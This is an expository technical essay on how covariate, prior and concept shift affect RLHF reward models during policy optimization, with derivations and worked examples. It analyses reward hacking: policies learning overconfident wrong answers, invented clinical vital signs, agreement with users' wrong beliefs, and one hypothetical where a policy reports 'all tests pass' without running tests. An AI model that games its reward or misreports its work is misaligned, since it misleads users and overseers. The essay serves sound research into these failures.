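# Covariate, prior and concept shift in reward models under policy optimization

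## What changes for a reward model when a policy is trained against it?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on judgements, made by people or other models, about which responses are good, and then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Christiano and others with popularizing the standard version in 2017, and describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

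A reward model learns from judgements of responses from one version of the language model. Training then changes the language model, so the reward model ends up scoring responses of a kind that nobody judged. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The three standard types are covariate shift, prior shift and concept shift. The type matters because a correction that works for one can be useless against another.

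### From labelled responses to a reward model

The process starts with an initial policy, π1, which is a language model that developers have usually already fine-tuned on example responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt s, the action is a whole response a, and π1(a|s) is the probability that the model writes a when given s.

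Developers sample responses from π1 and collect labels on them. Most often the label is pairwise: a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries of it and released about 65,000 such comparisons. A pointwise label is a judgement of one response alone, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for the answer to a mathematics problem. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain why comparisons won out for matters of taste. In early experiments people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. (Their own labellers picked the best of four responses, which spreads the cost of reading the prompt.)

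To turn comparisons into scores, researchers need an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r*(s, a), and the chance that a judge prefers a1 to a0 depends on the difference:

P(a1 preferred to a0 | s) = σ(r*(s, a1) − r*(s, a0)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin flip. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three units about 95%. The reward model r̂ is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With a_w for the winning response and a_l for the losing one, that means minimizing

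L(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(s, a_w) − r̂(s, a_l))].

For pointwise labels, the model outputs a probability that the response is correct, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that probability and the label.

The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, so a pairwise reward model has no natural zero and researchers have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A pointwise model that predicts the probability of correctness needs no such shift because its scale is fixed.

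Judges also often disagree. On Stiennon and colleagues' comparison tasks, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. A given response therefore has a distribution over labels, P(y|s, a), rather than one fixed label, and some types of shift differ in whether that distribution changes during training.

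### Policy optimization and the KL penalty

Policy optimization then changes the policy so that its responses score higher on r̂. In the reinforcement-learning version, the current policy, π, writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts π slightly towards the responses that scored well. The cycle then repeats with the new π. In the basic version, no human reviews the responses or scores during this loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy samples from its own current distribution, and for that reason it lists distribution shift among the central concerns.

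Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that doesn't change π1's parameters. The system samples n responses from π1 and keeps the one with the highest r̂. This selection still defines a new policy that also differs from π1.

Left alone, reinforcement learning can carry π very far from where it began. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for diverging from a reference policy, normally π1. The objective becomes

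maximize E[r̂(s, a)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π1(·|s)),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(a|s) / π1(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π1 would rarely write. The number β sets the price. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 samples costs about 6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and the best of 60,000 about 10.

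Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had similarly written that the penalty holds the policy near the range where the reward model is valid, and that if π moves far from the original model, the reward model "will suffer a large distributional shift". Researchers have thus treated policy optimization as a distribution-shift problem since they first applied RLHF to large language models.

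For a fixed reward model, the best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π(a|s) = π1(a|s) · exp(r̂(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the shift that policy optimization causes as exactly this, an exponential tilt of the reference policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same ideal policy to trace how a bias in the labels spreads: a shift in the raters' state moves the learned rewards, which in turn move the relative odds of two responses.

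The tilt also amplifies errors in the reward model. If r̂ = r* + e, where r* is the target reward and e is the error, the tilt factor splits into exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β), so the policy shifts probability toward overrated responses in the same way as toward good ones. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by one unit, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of that response by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An error on a response that π1 almost never wrote would have barely affected the training loss, but it can dominate the loss on responses from the tilted policy.

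Actual training runs only approximate the ideal policy because they stop early and some have no explicit penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set β to zero in most of the reinforcement-learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

### Overoptimization and how to observe it

Gao and colleagues called it overoptimization when optimization against a learned model goes on too long and begins to hurt the true objective. During that stage, the reward model's score keeps climbing while the true reward stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall, not just plateau. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists some forms of overoptimization, such as long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, or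 strings of rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that happen to raise the score.

Lambert separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at what it is optimizing, but that quantity diverges from the goal; for Lambert, the metric "was never quite right". This seems correct as a description of the policy. For the reward model, though, the failure looks much more like poor generalization, because a model that ranked π1's responses tolerably well now ranks π's responses badly. The two descriptions are compatible, since the reward model may have made some of these errors from the start, on responses too rare under π1 for anyone to notice.

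Observing any of this directly is expensive. One needs the target reward at many points in training, on responses that did not exist when the labelling took place, and one needs enough labels each time to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing the human judges with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose score counts as the truth by definition. Their procedure ran as follows:

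1. Sample pairs of responses from the policy and let the gold model label them, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
2. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels alone.
3. Optimize a policy against the proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.
4. Score the optimized policy's responses with both models, and follow the two scores as the policy moves away from π1.

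The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which served as a test set. It was deliberately made larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a much larger gold model imitates the usual situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. Aouad and colleagues later used the method at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts. They tried both the noiseless labels of the original design and noisy labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry formula.

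The gold model is a fixed function, so its scoring standard stays the same throughout the run. Human judges might change their standard, for instance if they meet a style of answer they have never seen before. An experiment that uses a gold reward model in place of human judges cannot detect such a change, which limits its use for classifying shifts.

### Three kinds of shift

The standard vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts a label y from an input x. For a reward model x is the prompt together with the response, (s, a). One can factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

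P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposes common definitions for a field in which researchers had used one name for different things and different names for the same thing. It defines dataset shift as any difference between the training and test versions of P(x, y). In each named type of shift, one factor of P(x, y) changes while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives an everyday example of each type.

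In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. An example is a model trained to detect opinions in posts from one social media platform and then used on another. The mix of posts differs between the platforms, but a given post expresses the same opinion on both.

Prior shift, also called label shift, changes P(y) but not P(x|y) in the second factorization. For example, a medical study might recruit equal numbers of infected and healthy people, while few people in the general population are infected. Infected people have the same symptoms in the study and in the general population.

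Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, suppose a model sorts a newspaper's articles into local and world news. If the newspaper moves to another city, the correct category for the same article can change.

Covariate and prior shift are easy to confuse because both normally change P(x) and P(y). Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, while prior shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged. Suppose 90% of infected people cough and 10% of healthy people do. In a study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people, someone who coughs has a 90% chance of being infected. In a population where 1% are infected, the chance is about 8%. This is prior shift, because P(x|y) is the same in both places but P(y|x) has fallen by a factor of about eleven. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use causal direction to separate the two terms. They reserve covariate shift for problems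 in which the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud, and prior shift for problems in which the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

Authors define "concept shift" in slightly different ways. When the input determines the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, as do Damke and Hüllermeier. When the label produces the input, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. Some authors they reviewed require only that P(y|x) change, and others use "concept drift" for any dataset shift. Requiring only a change in P(y|x) is more useful for reward models, because policy optimization always changes P(x), so a definition with a fixed P(x) could never apply. However, prior shift also changes P(y|x), as in the coughing example,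 where what counts as infection stays the same. A change in P(y|x) therefore doesn't show whether the standard of judgement changed or only the mix of cases.

The term "covariate shift" is also used loosely. According to the blog post *Dataset Shifts*, machine-learning papers often apply it to any change in the inputs, without checking whether P(y|x) stayed the same.

A shift may fit none of the definitions, for example when P(x) and P(y|x) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list such cases for completeness and call them "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They consider these shifts rarer than the named types but observe that adversaries tend to produce them. A spammer who studies a filter can change the incoming mail in any way that gets past it. Policy optimization resembles the spammer in one respect, since it moves inputs towards those that the reward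 model scores too highly.

### The reward model's two distributions

With pointwise labels, and on the simplest account of the pipeline, the reward model learns from the first of these distributions and does its work on the second:

Training: P(s) π1(a|s) P(y|s, a)

Use: P(s) π(a|s) P(y|s, a)

With pairwise labels, the policy's factor appears twice, once for each response, and the label y depends on both responses. As with single-response labels, the two distributions differ only in the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this setup for pairs, and the labelling term cancels in the ratio of the two distributions.

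The other two factors are assumed to be the same on both lines, but in practice they can differ. Developers may gather labels on one set of prompts and train the policy on another, so *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the two prompt distributions separate symbols. The training responses also need not come from a single π1. Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs from the initial policy, the current policy, human-written references and several baselines. The last factor stays the same only if judges would apply the same standard to π's responses as to π1's.

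Unlike the shifted distributions in most textbook examples, π depends on the model's own predictions, because it is trained against r̂. The second platform, or the general population, would exist whatever the model predicted. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case closer to that of π, in which a lender's model associates Oxfords with repayment and sneakers with default. If the lender starts approving everyone in Oxfords, that decision can change which applicants wear them. Reward models are always in this position, because they are trained in order to change the policy.

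The right repair depends on what has changed. If only the policy's factor has changed, the old labels are still correct, and one can keep them while giving more weight to examples that π would be likely to produce (importance weighting). If the frequency of labels has changed but the responses within each label have not, one can adjust for the new frequencies using the model's known error rates, often without any new labels. This adjustment fails when the prior-shift assumption is false. Damke and Hüllermeier showed that it often is on network data, and built a separate correction for covariate shift. If the judges' standard has changed, reweighting the old labels will not recover the new standard, and someone has to collect new judgements unless it is known how the standard changed.

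## Is the shift covariate by construction?

On the simplest account of RLHF, the shift is covariate by construction. Policy optimization changes how often the language model writes a given response, but it doesn't change the people who judge responses or the standard they apply. They would still call a response good after training if they would have called it good before. This fits the definition of covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the policy's move away from the feedback data as "the alignment analogue of covariate shift".

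The argument is short enough to write out. For pointwise labels, divide the probability of a labelled example under the current policy by its probability under the initial one:

P(s) π(a|s) P(y|s, a) / [P(s) π1(a|s) P(y|s, a)] = π(a|s) / π1(a|s).

The prompt term and the labelling term both cancel. For pairwise labels, Ackermann and colleagues get the product of two such ratios, one for the winning response and one for the losing response. Neither result depends on the label y, so if raters disagree about a response, the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts on it become more or less common by the same factor.

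The ratio exists only if π1 gives nonzero probability to every response π can generate. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition because their softmax never returns exactly zero. This guarantee is weak in practice, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under π1 has a well-defined ratio but will never appear in a labelled dataset.

### What the cancellation assumes

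If developers train the policy on different prompts from those they used for labelling, the ratio keeps a factor for the prompts. The shift is still covariate, since the prompt is part of the input, but it now comes from both the prompts and the policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates these two sources by bounding the total mismatch with a prompt coefficient multiplied by a policy coefficient. The separation is useful because developers can collect labels on new prompts before training starts, but they can't label the optimized policy's responses until that policy exists.

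The labelling terms cancel only if the same raters, or raters with the same standards, would judge both sets of responses.

The labels must also depend only on the text that the reward model sees. Raters can still run the code in a response before judging it, because the same code gives the same result whichever policy wrote it. The assumption can fail when raters see something that the policy can vary while the text stays the same. Suppose raters can read a log of the model's actions, but the reward model gets only the final message, "all tests pass". Under π1, that message might nearly always follow a real test run. An optimized policy might write it without running any tests, and raters who see this in the log would then give the same message a different label.

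A gold reward model meets all of these conditions except the one on prompts, because it is a fixed function of the prompt and response. Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimization when they trained policies against reward models trained to imitate one. So covariate shift is enough to produce overoptimization, without any change in the standard of judgement.

### Misspecification: the best fit depends on the policy

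If no label changes, a reward model that matched r* on every possible response would stay accurate however the policy changed. Covariate shift does harm only because r̂ is imperfect. It can be imperfect because the model is unable to represent r* or because the training data contain too few responses of some kind.

If a model has the right form, some setting of its parameters reproduces the true label probabilities exactly. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves that this setting remains optimal under the shift. At any input, the expected log loss of another setting exceeds that of the true one by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true setting is therefore at least as good at every input, and so also on average under any policy. With enough labels on sufficiently varied responses from π1, ordinary training finds parameters that are also right for π. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation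 is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) adds that in this case no other method, including those that reweight the data, can do better by more than a constant factor.

The proof fails when no setting is exactly right, that is, when the model is misspecified. The standard reference is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain Shimodaira's result with a linear model of a quadratic function, where the best-fitting line for one set of inputs can differ drastically from the best-fitting line for another.

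A simple example shows how this can happen with reward models. Suppose quality depends only on length and 300 words is ideal, so that r* = −(ℓ − 3)², with ℓ in hundreds of words. The reward model can only fit a straight line. With unlimited data, the least-squares line rises by 2 units per hundred words if responses are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, and falls by 2 if they are spread evenly between 300 and 500. Raters judge any given response the same way in both cases. A policy trained against the rising line would write longer and longer answers, and the reward model would keep scoring them higher.

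Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for RLHF in general. Let θ1 be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on π1's responses, and θπ the parameters with the lowest expected loss on π's responses. Writing L_π for the expected loss on π's responses, it follows by definition that

L_π(θ1) ≥ L_π(θπ).

As labels accumulate, ordinary training approaches the loss of θ1. Ackermann and colleagues expect the two sides to be equal typically only at the first update, when π is still π1. Statisticians call an estimator inconsistent if it settles on the wrong value even with unlimited data, and in that sense the usual reward model is an inconsistent estimator of θπ. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to decide in which direction to adjust the policy, so that direction is generally wrong too. They conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the optimal policy even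 with unlimited labels and unlimited training, and they interpret overoptimization as "covariate shift under model misspecification". (Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels with importance weights.)

This argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is or how fast it grows as the policy moves, and the inequality holds even if the gap is zero. "Optimal" here means optimal according to the best reward model available for π's responses, which may itself differ from human judgement. The argument also depends on Ackermann and colleagues' stated premise that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent.

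Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case and so makes it more robust to covariate shift, which would make that premise more plausible for a network with billions of parameters. But they also prove, for kernel ridge regression, that a flexible model can still be misspecified, for instance when it can only represent smooth functions and the true function has jumps. The fitted function then still depends on which inputs dominated the training data.

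Pairwise reward models have another source of misspecification that added capacity cannot remove. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns one number to each response. If raters tend to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no three numbers can reproduce their choices, and the best-fitting numbers depend on how often each pair occurs. Some misspecification seems hard to avoid, though the evidence is limited, and its size has to be measured.

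### Thin coverage: low training error, high regret

A reward model that could represent r* perfectly may still fail, because the data contain too few examples of some responses to rule out a large error on them. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, its shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Given an error limit ε and a regret limit L, they call a training distribution safe if every reward model with average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

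They show that if the training distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough ε always makes it safe. However, the ε that guarantees safety shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest input, and they show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, so the rarest has a probability very close to zero, and no feasible amount of labelling would get the error that low.

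For a fixed ε the results are negative. The proof starts with a bad policy whose responses together make up less than ε of the training distribution. A reward model can agree with r* everywhere else but give those responses the top score. Its average error is below ε because it is wrong on such a small share of the data, yet the policy that maximizes it is the bad one. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. The reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style while barely increasing its training error.

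No training distribution is safe in the extreme case where at least 1/ε bad policies have no responses in common. The shares of the training data taken up by each policy's responses can't add up to more than one, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less. With an error limit of ε = 1%, a hundred distinct harmful styles would be enough.

The KL penalty gives little protection against this. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the result for RLHF with pairwise labels and a KL penalty, in which the training distribution is unsafe whenever each prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy writes rarely enough. The penalty protects so little because of the exponential tilt. For a response with probability p under π1 to take up half of the optimized policy's output, its score has to exceed that of all the others by β · log((1 − p)/p). If p is one in a billion and β is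 0.1, a lead of about 2.1 units is enough. As p falls, the required lead grows only logarithmically, while the response's weight in the training loss shrinks in proportion to p.

These are worst-case results. A single badly behaved reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, and the theorems don't address how likely ordinary training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case and describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

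*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* offers a bound that depends on how far the policy has actually moved. It limits the gap between a policy's average score and its average true reward to

C · √(mean squared error of r̂ on the training distribution),

where the coverage coefficient C is the root mean square, over the training distribution, of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. C equals 1 when the two distributions agree and becomes very large when the policy favours responses that were rare in training.

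In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which rare, overrated responses became much more common. In one, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only the correct answer and the user's, and used a judge prompted to reward agreement with the user. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. With only two answers, the tilted policy can be computed exactly, and at β = 0.25 its error rate was 37.7%. The researchers then tried to repair the judge by substituting the true reward wherever they had a label. After they labeled 256 answers drawn from the initial model, the error rate was still above 33%, because about 97% of those answers were correct. The true reward stayed fixed throughout, so this is a clean case of covariate shift with thin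 coverage, although the researchers introduced the judge's error deliberately.

The error in their other experiment is less artificial. A judge scored clinical notes for completeness and rewarded documented vital signs, so it also rewarded invented ones. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, then trained a model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. A stronger language model, not a physician, provided the reference labels.

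### What the exponential tilt leaves unchanged

The exponential tilt follows from the KL-penalized objective in a few lines. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof for a single prompt s. The objective is

Σ π(a|s) r̂(s, a) − β Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π1(a|s)],

with both sums over responses a. Since r̂ equals β · log exp(r̂/β), the two sums merge into one:

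−β Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / [π1(a|s) exp(r̂(s, a)/β)] ).

The terms in square brackets add up to Z(s), not to one. Dividing them by Z(s) gives the exponential tilt, written π_tilt here, and the objective becomes

β log Z(s) − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_tilt(·|s)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π_tilt and positive otherwise, so π_tilt is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) concludes that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from π_tilt. If training stops early, the penalized reward falls short of the optimum by exactly β times the remaining divergence.

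For a given prompt, the tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β)/Z(s), which depends on the response only through its score. Two responses with equal scores get the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. Among responses with a given score v,

π_tilt(a | s, r̂ = v) = π1(a | s, r̂ = v).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this as a lemma and shows that best-of-n selection has the same property. When no two responses have the same score, best-of-n multiplies the probability density of a response with score v by n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(v) is the share of π1's responses that score v or less. This factor also depends only on the score.

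The share of good responses at a given score is the average of P(good|s, a) over the responses with that score. Covariate shift keeps P(good|s, a) fixed, and the tilt keeps the mix of responses at each score fixed, so the share stays the same. If 70% of π1's responses that score 1.5 on a prompt are good, then 70% of the tilted policy's responses with that score are good as well. Optimization changes only how often each score occurs. This is a stronger property than covariate shift, which allows the mix of responses at a given score to change.

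The property holds within each prompt, but pooling the prompts can hide it. In an example with two equally common prompts, half the responses to the first score 0 and half score 1, and 80% of those scoring 0 are good. All responses to the second score 0, and 20% are good. When the prompts are pooled, 40% of the responses scoring 0 are good. After a tilt with β = 0.5, far fewer responses to the first prompt score 0, so the second prompt supplies a larger share of the responses at that score, and the pooled percentage that are good falls to 26%. Someone looking at the pooled numbers might conclude that the raters had become stricter.

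Real training runs only approximate the tilt. Aouad and colleagues applied it directly by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, without training a policy. When a policy is trained, an update that makes one bulleted answer more likely will probably make other bulleted answers more likely too, whatever their scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity and the optimization procedure. Developers also often estimate the KL penalty from samples and clip extreme values, which changes the objective. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* finds that more data doesn't remove the resulting mismatch.

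The share of good responses at a given score can therefore drift in a real run even if the raters are perfectly consistent. This drift is compatible with the covariate-shift argument, which requires only that P(y|s, a) stays fixed, however the policy changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four types of response, and the reward model overrates confidence. It gives a score of 1 to type A (confident and right), 0 to type B (plain and wrong), 2 to type C (confident and wrong), and 0 to type D (plain and right). The table shows the probability of each type under the initial policy and under the tilted policy for three values of β.

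| | Initial policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident, right (score 1) | 0.300 | 0.496 | 0.556 | 0.214 |
| B: plain, wrong (score 0) | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.150 | 0.008 |
| C: confident, wrong (score 2) | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.274 | 0.778 |
| D: plain, right (score 0) | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Average score | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Share of good responses | 0.380 | 0.545 | 0.576 | 0.215 |
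| Share of good responses at score 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, while the share of good responses rises and then collapses. The share first rises because A displaces B, which the reward model correctly ranks lower. It peaks at about 0.59, when β is near 0.6. As β falls further, C displaces A. C starts out one-fifteenth as common as A, but at β = 0.25 the tilt multiplies its odds relative to A by e⁴, or about 55.

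*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a tilted policy's KL divergence from the initial policy as the average score divided by β, minus log Z. Here the divergences are 0.2, 0.8 and 2.7 nats. The whole rise and fall happens within a divergence that best-of-n sampling would reach with a few dozen samples.

The labels and the reward model's scores stay fixed throughout. A and D are always right, B and C are always wrong, and the share of good responses stays at 11.8% for score 0, 100% for score 1 and 0% for score 2. But the reward model becomes less useful as the policy changes. Given one good and one bad response drawn from the policy, it scores the good one higher 87% of the time under the initial policy, counting ties as half, then 77%, 35% and finally 1% under later policies.

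The coverage coefficient follows the same pattern, with values of 1.2, 2.2 and 5.5. If a good response is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the initial policy's responses is 0.4. At β = 0.25, the bound on the gap between average score and average quality is therefore 2.2, and the actual gap is 1.55. Labelling might not have caught the problem in time, because a sample of 100 responses from the initial policy has a 13% chance of containing no C.

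Best-of-n selection, with ties broken at random, also leaves the 11.8% at score 0 unchanged, and it also gives worse results when n is too large. The selected sample is good 81% of the time when n is 8 but only 13% of the time when n is 100, because 100 samples usually include at least one confident wrong answer, which the reward model scores highest.

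## Does a better policy amount to a prior shift?

Policy optimization is supposed to produce more good responses. If it raises the share of a model's answers that are correct from 30% to 65%, the frequency of the label has changed. This is a prior shift only if the new policy's correct answers resemble the old correct answers and its mistakes resemble the old mistakes.

### Pairwise labels have a fixed prior

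With pairwise labels, improving the policy can't change how often each label occurs. Suppose both responses come from the current policy, a judge sees them in random order, and the label records whether the first one wins. Swapping the responses swaps the label, and both orders are equally likely, so the first response wins half the time under any policy, as long as judges don't favour a position.

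The responses in the pairs do change, though. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that P(y) and P(x|y) together determine P(x), so the inputs can change only if one of them does. For a reward model trained on randomly ordered comparisons, P(y) stays at one half, so the change must be in P(x|y), which rules out prior shift.

(Developers often report how often a trained model beats a fixed baseline, and this win rate does rise. But that label records which model won, while the reward model's training label records which position won.)

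### When the tilt is exactly a prior shift

With pointwise labels the prior does move. For one prompt, the share of good responses is the average of P(good|s, a) over the policy's responses. Let y be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Differentiating this average under the exponential tilt gives

d E[y] / d(1/β) = Cov(y, r̂),

with the mean and covariance taken over the tilted policy's responses. As the KL penalty weakens, the share of good responses rises for as long as goodness and score are positively correlated among the responses the policy currently writes. Once the correlation turns negative, overoptimization begins.

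To see whether this counts as prior shift, compare the mix of responses within a label before and after the tilt. Bayes' rule gives

π(a|s, y) / π1(a|s, y) = exp(r̂(s, a)/β) / E[exp(r̂/β) | s, y],

where the expectation is over the initial policy's responses with label y. Prior shift requires this ratio to equal 1 for every response that can receive the label. So all the responses that can be good must have the same score, and all those that can be bad must have the same score. In other words, the tilt may depend only on the true label.

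Exact prior shift under a tilt requires a prompt for which the text of each response determines its label, and a reward model that gives one score to every good response and another to every bad one. If raters disagree about even one response, that response can be labeled good or bad, so the two scores must be equal and the tilt changes nothing.

A perfect answer checker for mathematics fits this description. If it scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, the tilt adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer and doesn't change the relative frequencies of the incorrect answers. The shift is then both a covariate shift and a prior shift, an overlap that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* also describes. But the checker makes no errors, so its scores need no correction.

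Even here, the condition holds only within a prompt. If the initial policy solves two equally common problems 10% and 80% of the time, a tilt that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine raises the pass rates to 50% and 97%. The harder problem's share of all correct answers rises from 11% to 34%, so the pooled distribution of correct answers changes even though the distribution for each problem does not.

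### An imperfect reward model changes the mix of bad responses

Any variation in score within a label breaks the condition, and the worst case is a reward model that overrates some of the bad responses. In the earlier four-response example, type B (plain and wrong) scored 0 and type C (confident and wrong) scored 2. Optimization concentrates the bad responses on type C. Suppose someone uses the same reward model to filter responses, accepting those that score 1 or more:

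| | Initial policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type C as a share of bad responses | 3% | 20% | 65% | 99% |
| Bad responses that the filter rejects | 97% | 80% | 35% | 1% |
| Good responses that the filter accepts | 79% | 91% | 97% | 99.5% |

Under prior shift, the last two rows would be constant, because the filter's decision depends only on the response and the distribution of responses within each label would stay the same. Instead, the filter becomes almost useless against bad responses, even though neither its rule nor the definition of a good response has changed.

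Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that a classifier's error rates measured under one class distribution may not carry over to another if the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that this concern applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that the rates can be expected to hold in interesting real domains of the other type. Policy optimization seems to fit Webb and Ting's warning, because types B and C are subclasses of the bad responses and the tilt makes them grow at different rates.

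### A perfect checker that appears to fail

The same effect appears in experiments with verifiers, which are models or programs that judge a single response. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study tasks where a response succeeds (y = 1) only if it meets two conditions, F and M. One verifier checks F alone, and a developer monitors it by testing how well its scores predict overall success on fresh responses.

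Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each label, so a pure prior shift would leave it unchanged. Cieślak and Łubiński split the failures into two groups and obtain

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross.

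Here q is the share of failures that satisfy F and fail only M. A_own is the AUC for separating successes from responses that fail F, which is what the verifier is meant to do. A_cross is the AUC for separating successes from failures that satisfy F. A perfect checker of F scores successes the same as failures that satisfy F, so its A_own is 1, its A_cross is 0.5, and its AUC is 1 − q/2.

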